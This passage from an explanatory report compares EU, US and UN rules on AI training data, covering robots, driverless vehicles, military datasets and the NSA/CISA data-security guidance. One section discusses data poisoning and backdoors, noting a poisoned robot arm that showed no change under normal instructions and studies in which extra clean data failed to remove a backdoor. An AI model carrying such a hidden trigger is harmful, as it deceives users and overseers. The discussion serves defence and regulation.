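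A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly.

Retraining a robot on new data can change how it behaves without changing its hardware, but neither the amended article nor its explanatory passage specifies whether such retraining is a significant design change. If it isn't, the exemption could let a company keep adding outside data to an old model for years without having to meet Article 10.

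### Military systems, research and vehicles

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows. The exemption requires exclusive use, so if a company sold a drone detector in the EU to both an army and a civilian airport, the airport's version would not be exempt.

The same article exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts development work before a product goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless someone sells them or puts them into service as high-risk systems. A student can therefore train a robot arm on community data without meeting Article 10, but EU data protection law still applies if the data includes videos of identifiable people.

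Vehicles also fall largely outside the Act, because its first annex places them in Section B, which covers products with their own approval systems. The data duties apply directly only to products in Section A, such as toys and medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists civil aviation security, two- and three-wheeled vehicles and agricultural vehicles in Section B, which also includes cars and civilian drones.

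Only a few articles of the Act apply to Section B products. One lets member states allow road tests and other real-world tests under an agreed plan. Others require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 10, into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. Carmakers themselves do not have to comply with Article 10.

### What changed for machinery

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Makers of high-risk industrial robots would otherwise have had to meet Articles 10 and 15 directly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German workplace safety standards body KAN, the proposal came at short notice and was long contentious. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

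The EU is supposed to reintroduce the data requirements for machinery through its Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add rules for high-risk AI to that regulation, and these rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the relevant high-risk requirements and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. This is a stronger obligation than the one for cars, where the Commission only has to take the requirements into account. Until the Commission publishes the rules, a robot maker can't know how closely they will follow Article 10.

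Some robots will fall outside both sets of rules. The amendment excludes AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This exclusion would probably cover software that only chooses the order in which a robot packs boxes, but it would not cover software that stops the arm when a person reaches in.

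### The American guidance on data security

In May 2025, US security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published advice that applies to all kinds of AI systems. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the foreign partners, covers three areas of risk:

- The data supply chain, where data from a third party may be wrong by accident or on purpose, and may also affect models built on the first one.
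- Maliciously modified data, including data poisoning and altered descriptions of the data.
- Data drift, where the inputs to a working system gradually come to differ from its training data.

The guidance gives ten general practices, including using reliable sources, recording the data's origin and every later change in a signed log, checking hashes, controlling access, encrypting data and repeating risk assessments. It recommends a signature method that quantum computers can't break, which rules out RSA.

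The agencies recommend checking outside data before accepting it, keeping suspicious items out of storage and signing the dataset on arrival. Developers should consider asking the supplier to certify that the dataset contains no data known to be compromised. They should store any permanently altered item, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of what changed. Before each training run, they should check the database's certificate and stop if the check fails. They should retest the model whenever they add new data or user feedback.

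Later experiments cast doubt on part of the agencies' advice, which is to add clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned examples. Extra clean data gave little protection in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and sometimes strengthened the backdoor in those by Clarke and colleagues.

The guidance also gives a rule of thumb that slow changes in a system's performance suggest drift, while abrupt ones suggest tampering. A developer who relied on this rule could miss the poisoning of the robot arm, which showed no detectable change with normal instructions. The developer could also mistake the effect of Russia's striped trucks for tampering, because the trucks could cause a sudden drop in detection even though nobody had touched the training data.

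The agencies acknowledge that filtering very large datasets is a "best-effort endeavor" for which they can't yet prescribe precise methods. Their guidance is also voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

### Rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, UN Regulation No. 185 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The forum adopted a parallel global technical regulation, No. 26, for countries with other certification systems.

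Both rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in use, according to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The safety management system is the manufacturer's organised process for finding and controlling risks, and the safety case is its documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must also report on vehicles in use. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, take a similar approach.

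An authority that reviews a safety case has to be able to judge how the manufacturer developed its AI, including the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* summarises a warning, made in a proposal to the UN forum, that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing such development. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in October 2026 the Netherlands suggested requiring manufacturers to have an AI management system covering the whole life of the data, as well as model development, testing and changes. Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own rules, because the cause of their errors is hard to trace.

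The Dutch system would avoid having to reapprove every model update. Earlier UN recommendations, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), call for renewed certification before an update significantly changes a certified function. The two positions are compatible only if someone can tell in advance which updates are significant. The effect of Waymo's August 2025 release on how its cars behaved around school buses became clear only after the updated cars were on the road.

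Another UN document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats each retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and a controlled update. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's experts plan to draft amendments to the new regulations by January 2028 and complete them by January 2029. Any specific requirements for training data may therefore be years away.

Manufacturers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs or errors of a vehicle's AI, including its trained model. It would therefore cover a car that overlooked pedestrians because labellers had left them out of the training data. Like other ISO documents, it binds a company only if a law or contract makes it compulsory.

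In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 185 does not apply. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. The update may include chapters on remote assistance, testing methods and data governance. For now, the main federal constraint on Waymo is the duty to recall vehicles with safety defects, which applies only after a fault has appeared.

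### The rules in each case

The AI Act's data requirements probably don't cover VirusTotal's data either, because ordinary antivirus software is not a listed high-risk use and is not normally a safety component of a regulated product. The table compares the rules for the four main cases. Voluntary guidance from the NSA and CISA could be useful in all four.

| Case | AI Act's data duties | Other binding rules | Voluntary rules or advice |
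|---|---|---|---|
| LeRobot's community datasets | None for hobbyists and researchers. Companies that sell high-risk industrial robots trained on them will face separate machinery rules by August 2028 | Data protection law if people are identifiable, and the datasets' licences | Hugging Face's recording checklist |
| Waymo in Austin | None, because the cars operate outside the EU. In the EU, vehicle approval law would apply instead | US recall law and Texas traffic law | NHTSA's guidance and ISO/PAS 8800 |
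| Ukraine's battlefield dataset | None for exclusively military systems | Ukraine's resolution on who may use the data and how | No published standard for label quality |
| VirusTotal | Probably none | VirusTotal's terms for companies that receive its data | The testing industry's recommendations on certifying engines |
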